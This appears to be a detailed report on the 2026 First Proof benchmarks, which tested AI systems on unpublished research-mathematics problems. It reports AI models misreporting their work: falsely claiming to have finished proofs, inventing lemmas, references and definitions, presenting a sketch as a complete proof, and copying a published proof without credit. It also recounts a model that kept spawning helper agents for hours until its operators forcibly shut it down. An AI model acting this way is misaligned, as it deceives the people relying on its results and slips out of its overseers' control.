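On other problems, the models often answered an easier question. For Problem 3, the best answer was a random process that copied the given formula, an approach Williams had ruled out. It used the standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes random moves and accepts or rejects them by comparing the desired probabilities. The algorithm works for any probabilities, so using it shows nothing specific about these. Some answers disguised the copying by substituting an equivalent formula. Others replaced the polynomials in the question with simpler, related ones, for which Williams and two co-authors had already published a solution.

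Other arguments from the models rested on false premises. On Problem 1, one model's argument assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure has the same events of probability zero as the free field, a simpler random field without interactions. The rest of the argument was valid, but the false assumption led to the wrong answer. On Problem 7, the proofs relied on a false lemma about maps without fixed points. Weinberger refuted it with a simple counterexample, a line shifted along itself.

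The prompts also specified publication standards, but the models still cited Hairer's sketch as a full proof and, on Problem 5, invented lemmas.

On Problem 6, Gemini claimed a proof, but the end of its argument was vague. ChatGPT said it could not answer and instead gave a correct partial result, that the constant c can be at most 1/2. This is the only such admission the organisers mention. Aletheia's ability to return no answer therefore distinguished it from the public models, apart from how many problems it solved.

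### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model could already solve Problems 9 and 10 when researcher James Lee tried it over a weekend. It solved at least three more as training continued, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4, so the five solutions came from several versions of the model.

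On 14 February, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). By 20 February, OpenAI had concluded from the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis that its proof for Problem 2 was wrong. It still considered its proofs for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 likely to be correct and described several others as under review.

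People at OpenAI took part in four ways:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

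The editor who published Kolda's essay calls the suggested retries "strictly against the rules". That is probably right, since choosing which strategy to retry is a mathematical judgement, and the organisers had ruled out human input for any mathematical idea. The requests for clarification are a borderline case, and the DeepMind team had avoided making such requests.

OpenAI does not say which proofs received which kind of help. It published example prompts that "aim to simulate" its exchanges with the model, but these cannot replace the complete transcripts the organisers had requested. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the five the model would have solved alone.

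The proofs have held up well where others have checked them. The agent Archon formalized the proofs for Problems 4 and 6 in Lean, which is stronger evidence of correctness than exists for any of Aletheia's proofs. For Problems 5, 9 and 10, OpenAI relies on feedback from unnamed experts.

### Academics and amateurs

In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos say they "AI-solved" Problems 3 and 10 but describe both solutions as still under audit. No later verdict on either appears to be public.

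The team found that a single prompt was never enough. They alternated between asking for new strategies and asking for a strict check of the latest proof, and they lost count of how often a model wrongly reported that it had finished. Models could find errors in proofs of problems they could not solve, so the team had one model take apart and rewrite every step and another check the rewrite. Aletheia also separates generator from verifier, but the team used different models for the two roles, which reduces the risk that both miss the same errors.

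In one run, Armstrong and his co-authors let a model use as many helper agents as it liked. It kept launching new ones for hours, and they had to shut it down by force. The helpers could return 60 pages at a time. They concluded that people should keep asking for the shortest outline of an argument during the search, instead of cutting the text at the end.

In another run, a model found a very recent paper that claimed almost exactly the theorem it needed. The people running it suspected that the paper came from another First Proof participant, and told the model not to use any reference from 2026. Any system with web access that week, including Aletheia, could also have been helped or misled by attempts posted online, depending on whether they were correct.

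*A First Proof Sprint* shows how unreliable a system's checks on itself can be. J. Corneli describes using several copies of Anthropic's Claude to write proofs and OpenAI's Codex to criticise them. The agents drafted answers to all ten problems in under two hours and revised them over about 55 hours. The criticism helped replace an early claim to have solved everything with a list of complete, partial and conditional results.

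But the list still contains serious errors. It gives Problem 1 the highest rating for both the mathematics and the checking, although the proof reaches the wrong answer. The proof starts from the same false link to the free field that Hairer had seen in the organisers' tests. The list rates the solution to Problem 7 as complete but only partly checked, although that solution claims to construct a manifold that cannot exist. The rating for Problem 3 is also generous, since the automatic checker had verified only two steps and called seven others plausible.

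Other people worked on single problems. The group at Georgia left Problem 8 unfinished. On 10 February, Wolz and Althöfer (2026) claimed a full proof of Problem 4 in *Proof of the Finite Free Stam Inequality*, but no independent confirmation appears to be public.

### The results side by side

In the table, "no claim" means that OpenAI published an attempt but did not list it as likely to be correct.

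| Problem | Organisers' tests (judged by the contributors) | Aletheia (judged by experts whom its developers chose) | OpenAI's model (judged by OpenAI) | Academics and amateurs (mostly their own claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | No solution | No claim | One claim, with the wrong answer |
| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Withdrawn | One claim, unconfirmed |
| 3 | Trivial, or a different problem | No solution | No claim | Two claims, unconfirmed |
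| 4 | Wrong | No solution | Likely correct, with a later Lean version | One claim, unconfirmed; one proof up to degree 4 |
| 5 | Right theorem, sketchy proof | Correct | Likely correct | One claim of limited scope |
| 6 | No valid proof | No solution | Likely correct, with a later Lean version | One proof of a special case |
| 7 | Wrong | Correct | No claim | One claim, with the wrong answer |
| 8 | Repairable errors | Correct according to five of seven experts | No claim | One claim, unconfirmed; one unfinished attempt |
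| 9 | Essentially correct | Correct | Likely correct | Computational evidence, no full proof |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Likely correct | One claim under audit; one conditional result |

Aletheia solved six of the ten problems and OpenAI solved five. Both solved problems 5, 9 and 10, so together they solved eight. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Williams said she was surprised that each system solved several problems that the other could not.

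The systems worked under different conditions, so these results are not a ranking. The organisers ran each query once. OpenAI could retry for a week, with an improving model and suggestions from people. The DeepMind team ran a fixed procedure on two versions of its agent, with far more computation than an ordinary Deep Think query. OpenAI has not said how much computation it used. Aletheia's lead of six to five also depends on the disputed proof for Problem 8.

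The judges also applied different standards. Abouzaid counted repairable gaps in proofs for Problem 8 as errors, but most of the DeepMind team's experts did not. The table's row for Problem 8 might look different if the two groups had exchanged proofs.

Scientific American counted three problems solved with public tools, the two from the organisers' tests and one more, and eight solved by Google and OpenAI. Having more attempts to choose from does not explain the gap, because many outside groups also tried the problems. The magazine suggests three other explanations: better unreleased models, better software around the models, and undisclosed human help. OpenAI has confirmed that it used an unreleased model and some human help. For Aletheia, the most likely explanation is its loop and the amount of computation it used. Aletheia A used the same base model as the February version of Deep Think,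 yet it solved four problems.

### The four problems Aletheia left unanswered

The evidence on why Aletheia failed on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6 is indirect. Feng and colleagues do not say what the agent tried, except that Aletheia B produced a candidate for Problem 3 that the extra check rejected. The human proofs and the failures of other models suggest a partial explanation. On Problems 5 and 9, which Aletheia solved, an earlier paper provided a good outline, while on Problems 1, 3 and 4 the closest known result suggests an argument that does not work.

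**Problem 1.** The Φ⁴ measure and the free field have the same events of probability zero in two dimensions but not in three, so an argument that carries the two-dimensional result over to three will fail. Rough estimates also help little, because three is the borderline dimension for the question Hairer asked.

Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the answer is no by finding a test that separates the two distributions. They calculate a corrected version of a random field's cube at finer and finer resolution N, averaged against the added function ψ. The correction includes the field multiplied by a number that grows at least as fast as log N, so adding ψ to the field adds a term of at least that order. The random fluctuations grow only about as fast as the square root of log N. Dividing the result by a power of log N between ½ and 1 therefore gives a quantity that tends to zero for the original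 fields and to infinity for the shifted ones. This means the two distributions have no typical fields in common.

An agent that could search might have started from Hairer's old sketch, but Howlett reports that the models in the organisers' tests could not fill in its gaps.

**Problem 3.** The solver has to invent a process before proving anything about it. The human solution, in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials* (2026), introduces the interpolation t-Push TASEP, in which particles on a ring displace one another. The known process for the simpler polynomials is an obvious model for it, but has the wrong long-run probabilities. A verifier can be used to rule out bad candidates, but the solver still has to come up with a good one.

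**Problem 4.** Each polynomial p in this problem has a number Φ(p) that grows as its roots crowd together. The task is to prove that

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q),

where p ⊞ q is the combined polynomial. For quadratics this is easy. If the two roots are a distance d apart, 1/Φ is d²/2. The formula for combining polynomials makes the squared distances add up exactly, so the two sides are equal. The difficulty starts at higher degrees. The agents in Corneli's sprint got as far as degree 4.

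The inequality resembles a classical one by Stam about sums of independent random variables. Nelson Blachman's proof of Stam's inequality uses the joint distribution of a variable and the sum, which has no obvious equivalent for polynomials. In the organisers' tests, ChatGPT tried to follow Blachman's proof and failed. Srivastava noticed that ChatGPT's plan never used the fact that the combined polynomial has only real roots, although the inequality is false without such a condition.

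The human authors also had trouble with the direct approach. In *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (2026), Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier explain that they could write down formulas for the relevant matrices but could not see how to get a proof from them. They instead used a theorem about hyperbolic polynomials, a class of polynomials in several variables that generalises those with only real roots. In further AI-assisted work prompted by the problem, *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and $p$-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) proposes a family of related inequalities with an adjustable exponent and conjectures that their behaviour changes when the exponent is 2.

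**Problem 6.** This failure is the most puzzling, because the question is easy to understand and no similar result seems to lead the solver astray. *An Attempt at "First Proof"* (2026) takes up this problem because it was the only one of the ten that its author fully understood on first reading, though he knew little about the field. Corneli's agents built the set one vertex at a time and used a barrier, as Spielman did. They proved the result for complete networks, in which every two vertices are joined, but could not control a necessary average in general. The hard part may therefore be finding the right quantities to track rather than finding the general idea.

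OpenAI's success on Problems 4 and 6 shows that the best models in February could solve them. Lee mentions that both come from fields familiar to many people at OpenAI. This would have made it easier to spot a promising strategy or a correct proof, although Lee does not say that these problems received more human help than others.

No AI solution to Problem 1 or 3 from the week of the challenge seems to have been independently confirmed. Scientific American's total of eight in March cannot include either, because the companies' own lists already account for all eight. Models have improved a lot since then and may well be able to prove both results. But the official proofs have been online since 13 February, so a solution now would not show that a model could have found one unaided. Abouzaid and colleagues had accepted from the start that they could not reuse the questions after publishing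 them, so later tests needed new problems.

### Reactions in February and March

Early press coverage was lukewarm. Howlett wrote on 14 February that AI was not about to replace mathematicians and that no system had come close to solving all ten problems. Kevin Barreto, who had worked with the DeepMind team on the Erdős problems, said he was "somewhat disappointed", but Armstrong had heard from colleagues who were in shock. Aletheia's solutions did not become public until 18 February, so this coverage mainly reflects the organisers' tests, OpenAI's claims and the amateur attempts.

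Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". Aletheia B's proof for Problem 7 does not fit that description, since it depends on Kasparov's work from the 1980s. Abouzaid was also surprised by how much effort the companies had put in. Williams asked how anyone could judge the human share of a solution once people were involved.

By March, opinions had become more favourable. Williams said the organisers were "quite impressed", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that the systems had done better than he expected. In February he had predicted that public models would produce two or three clearly correct solutions. That was about right for those models, but the companies' internal models produced more. He complained that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some of it overstated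 a theorem from the literature, and some had a crucial mistake hidden in a tedious calculation.

The Harvard Mathematics Department later gave the combined score as "at least six of 10", a more cautious figure than Scientific American's eight.

The companies responded differently to doubts about human help. The DeepMind team denied that anyone had intervened while Aletheia produced its solutions. OpenAI conceded that its "fast sprint" had been less clean than a properly controlled evaluation and said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous one with the organisers. Abouzaid said the organisers would have to run any non-public model themselves, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing".

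## Controlled tests on new problems in June and October 2026

After the February trial, the First Proof organisers held two more benchmarks, in June and October 2026, each with ten new problems. They tested only models that the public can use. This time they ran every system themselves, and the developers did not choose the judges. Aletheia took part in neither benchmark, so the results are only indirect evidence about it, but several of the tested systems use a similar loop of writing and checking.

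### What the organisers changed

In February, nobody could verify how much people had helped the systems. For the second batch, the organisers copied each team's code to a fresh rented server, gave it the ten problems and collected its answers within 24 hours. Nobody was allowed to suggest a strategy or ask for a clarification. A program could try a problem many times, but it had to choose its final answer by itself. These rules would have excluded Aletheia's best-of-2 result.

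The organisers also took over the judging, which DeepMind and OpenAI had arranged for themselves in February. The problems' authors suggested referees, and 30 of them met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to read the solutions. The solutions carried random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and each had two or three readers. The editors then combined the reports on each solution into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

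Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor from major revisions, a question that had also divided the experts on Aletheia's proof for Problem 8. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to call a revision minor if they trusted a competent mathematician to repair the error without needing to see the repair. They also told referees that bad citations should not lower the rating of a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". In February, it had been unclear whether missing theorem numbers could disqualify a proof.

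The organisers also had an expert referee every human solution before the test, because in the first batch one official proof had omitted a case and the wording of Problem 5 was ambiguous. To prevent leaks, contributors could try their questions only on models whose providers stored none of the data. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because the answers followed quickly from published results.

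Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes these trials from a contributor's point of view. The models could not search the web in this mode and invented references, but the contributors had the impression that the models' proofs were more often correct than with web access. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it is a reason not to assume that search always helps.

The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, logs and costs. For Aletheia, by contrast, Google has given the computation only in relative terms.

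The second batch was less financially independent of AI companies than the February trial, which had no funding. It received foundation grants and unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's model was one of those tested. The organisers spent the donations on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for the referees, and paid nothing to the editors or directors. The solutions were also anonymous, which made it harder for a referee to favour a donor.

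### June: six or seven out of ten

The organisers tested four systems. "Passed" in the table means that the verdict was essentially flawless or minor revisions.

| System | Developer | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | One query per problem | 5 | $117 |
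| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six, but it returned nothing on Problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT's solution to that problem was essentially flawless, and ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. The organisers therefore thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 too, for a total of seven. They seem to have adopted this count by October, when they described its new score of nine as two more than before.

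Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also gives the best result as six or seven, but attributes the range to answers on the border of the "minor revisions" category.

Problem 3 shows that even a clear pass can be hard to interpret. It concerns a set of coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

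Two small examples rule out most of the larger values of p. With three coins of weight 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two coins must land heads. This has probability 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p in that range. With two coins of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, both must land heads. This has probability p², which is also less than p.

For smaller p, even the contributors had only a partial answer. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old and still only partly solved. ProofCouncil did not find that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The result for p = 2/k appears to be new. All three referees asked only for minor revisions, although ProofCouncil's critic had rejected the solution in every round.

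### What the loops added

In ProofCouncil, as in Aletheia, one model call writes a proof and another criticises it. One critic reviews the drafts over several rounds, and a fresh critic that is not given the earlier discussion must approve the final version. The model writing the proof can also query a "council" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or request a computation.

The fresh critic was most useful on Problem 10, where *ProofCouncil* reports that it rejected all seven drafts the regular critic had accepted. The referees later found that the solution needed major revisions. This fits the DeepMind team's observation that a model judges a proof better when it does not see the reasoning that produced it. The safeguard can still fail. On Problem 8, a critic accepted a proof whose central claim had no support in the papers it cited.

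ProofCouncil answered nine problems and passed on six of them. ChatGPT passed on four of the same nine. Problem 5, which shows the difference well, asks whether a random string that gets an infinitely sharp push wherever it crosses zero can settle into more than one long-run distribution. ChatGPT's answer relied on a theorem as if it held for all starting positions, when it holds only for almost all of them, and this hid the main difficulty. ProofCouncil first proved that the push is weak enough that any event impossible without it is also impossible with it. A standard argument then shows that there is at most one long-run distribution. The referees called this proof novel and essentially flawless. Its intermediate result is stronger than the one in the human proof, which took four to five weeks to produce.

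But a loop doesn't always help. UCLA's harness used the same base model as a single ChatGPT query and cost 41 times as much, but its answers passed on the same five problems. ProofCouncil spent about three fifths of its budget on the three problems where its answers failed, including $951 on Problem 4. Its solutions to Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9 cost less than $90 each. As with Aletheia's long search on Problem 7 in February, heavy computation mainly reflected a problem's difficulty and did not guarantee a correct answer.

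Momus was the only entry built mainly on a Google model. Its results are poor evidence about Aletheia because it used Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different harness, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted the run.

### Common faults in June

The referees often found routine steps explained in great detail and the hardest step skipped with a phrase such as "standard arguments". The experts who read Aletheia's proof for Problem 8 had a similar complaint. Srivastava told Eric Moskowitz, a Harvard staff writer, that such answers had an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations where nobody needed them. Such uneven detail makes a proof harder to check, because a reader who samples a few steps will mostly find sound ones.

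ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such result. Momus based its answer to Problem 10 on an invented definition.

The correct solutions also had faults. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had solved in a recent paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some copied his terms and the letters he used as labels. Two did not cite his paper, and the third cited it only for background. The organisers write that a journal would have treated this as plagiarism by a human author, but all three solutions passed because the mathematics was right.

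### October: penalties for wrong answers

Human proofs in the third batch could be up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in June and five in February. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each and without human input. About 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct but plagiarised proof no longer received a single mixed verdict.

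First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) names the five systems and their base models. First Proof's press release on the results (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for three of the five systems, and the table shows these numbers.

| System | Developer | Base models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and others | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
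| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | One query per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | Independent team | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | — |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | — (some problems left blank) |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The organisers introduced negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than return a wrong proof. In a simplified scheme where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Submitting it is better than leaving a blank only if p is more than one half.

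The DeepMind team had designed Aletheia with the same aim. On the simplified scale, Aletheia A would score 2 for its four correct and two wrong answers in February. Aletheia B would score 4, or 2 if its disputed proof counted as wrong. A system that answered all ten problems and got four right would score −2.

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof. The harness solved two more problems for about 52 times the money. The organisers worry that access to computation may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

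Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its run cost about $2,000, and every solution contained major errors. Reviewers rated it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a December 2025 model that the organisers had used in their February tests. The gap between open and closed models therefore looks much larger in research mathematics than on general tests, where the research group Epoch AI had measured it at about four months. The organisers plan to test open and closed models separately in January 2027.

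Citations were better in October than in June, but referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven for ProofCouncil. Exposition was generally weak, so even a correct proof could take a lot of work to read. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

Aletheia scored six out of ten in February, and ProofCouncil scored six out of ten in June and nine in October. These scores are for different sets of problems, so they don't show that the two systems are equally good or that ProofCouncil is three problems ahead of Aletheia.

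In February the organisers knowingly kept some problems that public models could solve, but for June they used only problems that no model had solved in the preliminary trials. Those trials did not include GPT-5.5 Pro. The human proofs also became longer with each batch. These changes probably made the later sets harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

The scores also depend on the mix of subjects. In June, the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Williams said that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the literature but were not necessarily harder. A batch with two more problems like Schwartz's could raise every score without any change in the models.

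Even if the sets were equally difficult, the scores could differ by chance. If a system had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on two sets of ten would differ by two or more about 39% of the time. First Proof's finding that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself.

The same system can also do better or worse on the same problem from one attempt to the next. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) describes an agent that made eight independent attempts to disprove a conjecture about how many different sums and products a set of numbers must have. Seven attempts succeeded and one ended with an incomplete argument. A benchmark that runs each system once would record only one of these outcomes.

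Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system faced the same problems under the same rules. Comparing Aletheia with ProofCouncil would require running both on a new set of problems, because the solutions to the old ones are now public.

### Aletheia's absence

Aletheia could not enter the June benchmark because Google had not released it. Castelvecchi reports that the same rule excluded the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The organisers also turned down offers to test internal models, but Moskowitz does not say which companies made them, so it is not publicly known whether Google offered Aletheia. Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the laboratories' internal models tested, to find out what the most advanced systems could do.

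In October, the organisers again required publicly available models and open-source harnesses, so Google would have had to publish Aletheia's code to enter it. None of the five entries came from Google, though ProofCouncil used Gemini 3.1 Pro as one of its supporting models. Neither Google nor the organisers seem to have given a specific reason for Aletheia's absence.

The organisers also began an informal public experiment on 17 June with two problems. They set aside Gilbert's problem, among others, for this experiment because AI was progressing so quickly in combinatorics that the remaining difficulty seemed unlikely to last. Anyone could take part using any system, including an unreleased one. The organisers asked for complete transcripts and a record of the resources used, but did not check whether solutions were autonomous or correct. A Google team could have tried Aletheia on these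 problems, but no Google entry appears to be public.

Google's later work in mathematics does not fill the gap. AlphaProof Nexus, which appeared in Science in October, is one of the company's systems that use formal proofs, whereas Aletheia writes in prose. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. These groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work on an internal version of Gemini 4. Carlo Pagano, who co-wrote the Aletheia report, guided them.

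A computer checked the main theorems, which is stronger evidence of correctness than the expert votes on Aletheia's proofs. But a mathematician guided the agents, so the result is not evidence of what they can do alone. It also covers one chosen problem rather than a fixed set, so it gives no success rate.

### AI mathematics by the end of 2026

AI systems have since solved problems far more important than the lemmas in the first batch. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and in July Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released results on ten open problems on 1 August, all with Lean proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) dates OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the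 seven Millennium Prize problems, to 8 September. AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

FrontierMath barely distinguishes the best models any more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Aletheia's February results therefore no longer indicate the limits of AI in mathematics.

The failure rate behind most of the famous results is unknown. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the human help. He cites First Proof's second batch as an independent assessment under controlled conditions.

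In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom applied similar controls to 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and required a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the others scored zero. Aletheia had produced four new solutions from 700 problems in December 2025, but those were mostly obscure rather than difficult, so the two rates cannot be compared directly either.

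Lean has also changed what experts have to judge. They have to check a prose proof like Aletheia's for errors and gaps. When the proof is in Lean, they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes in its report on OpenAI's ten problems. They have to check the match because a valid proof can answer the wrong question, as many of Aletheia's did on the Erdős problems.

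A Lean proof can also be certain without being readable. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that Lean certified the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a complete human-readable proof. The first guides for human readers reduced the central inequality to assumptions that the guides did not prove.
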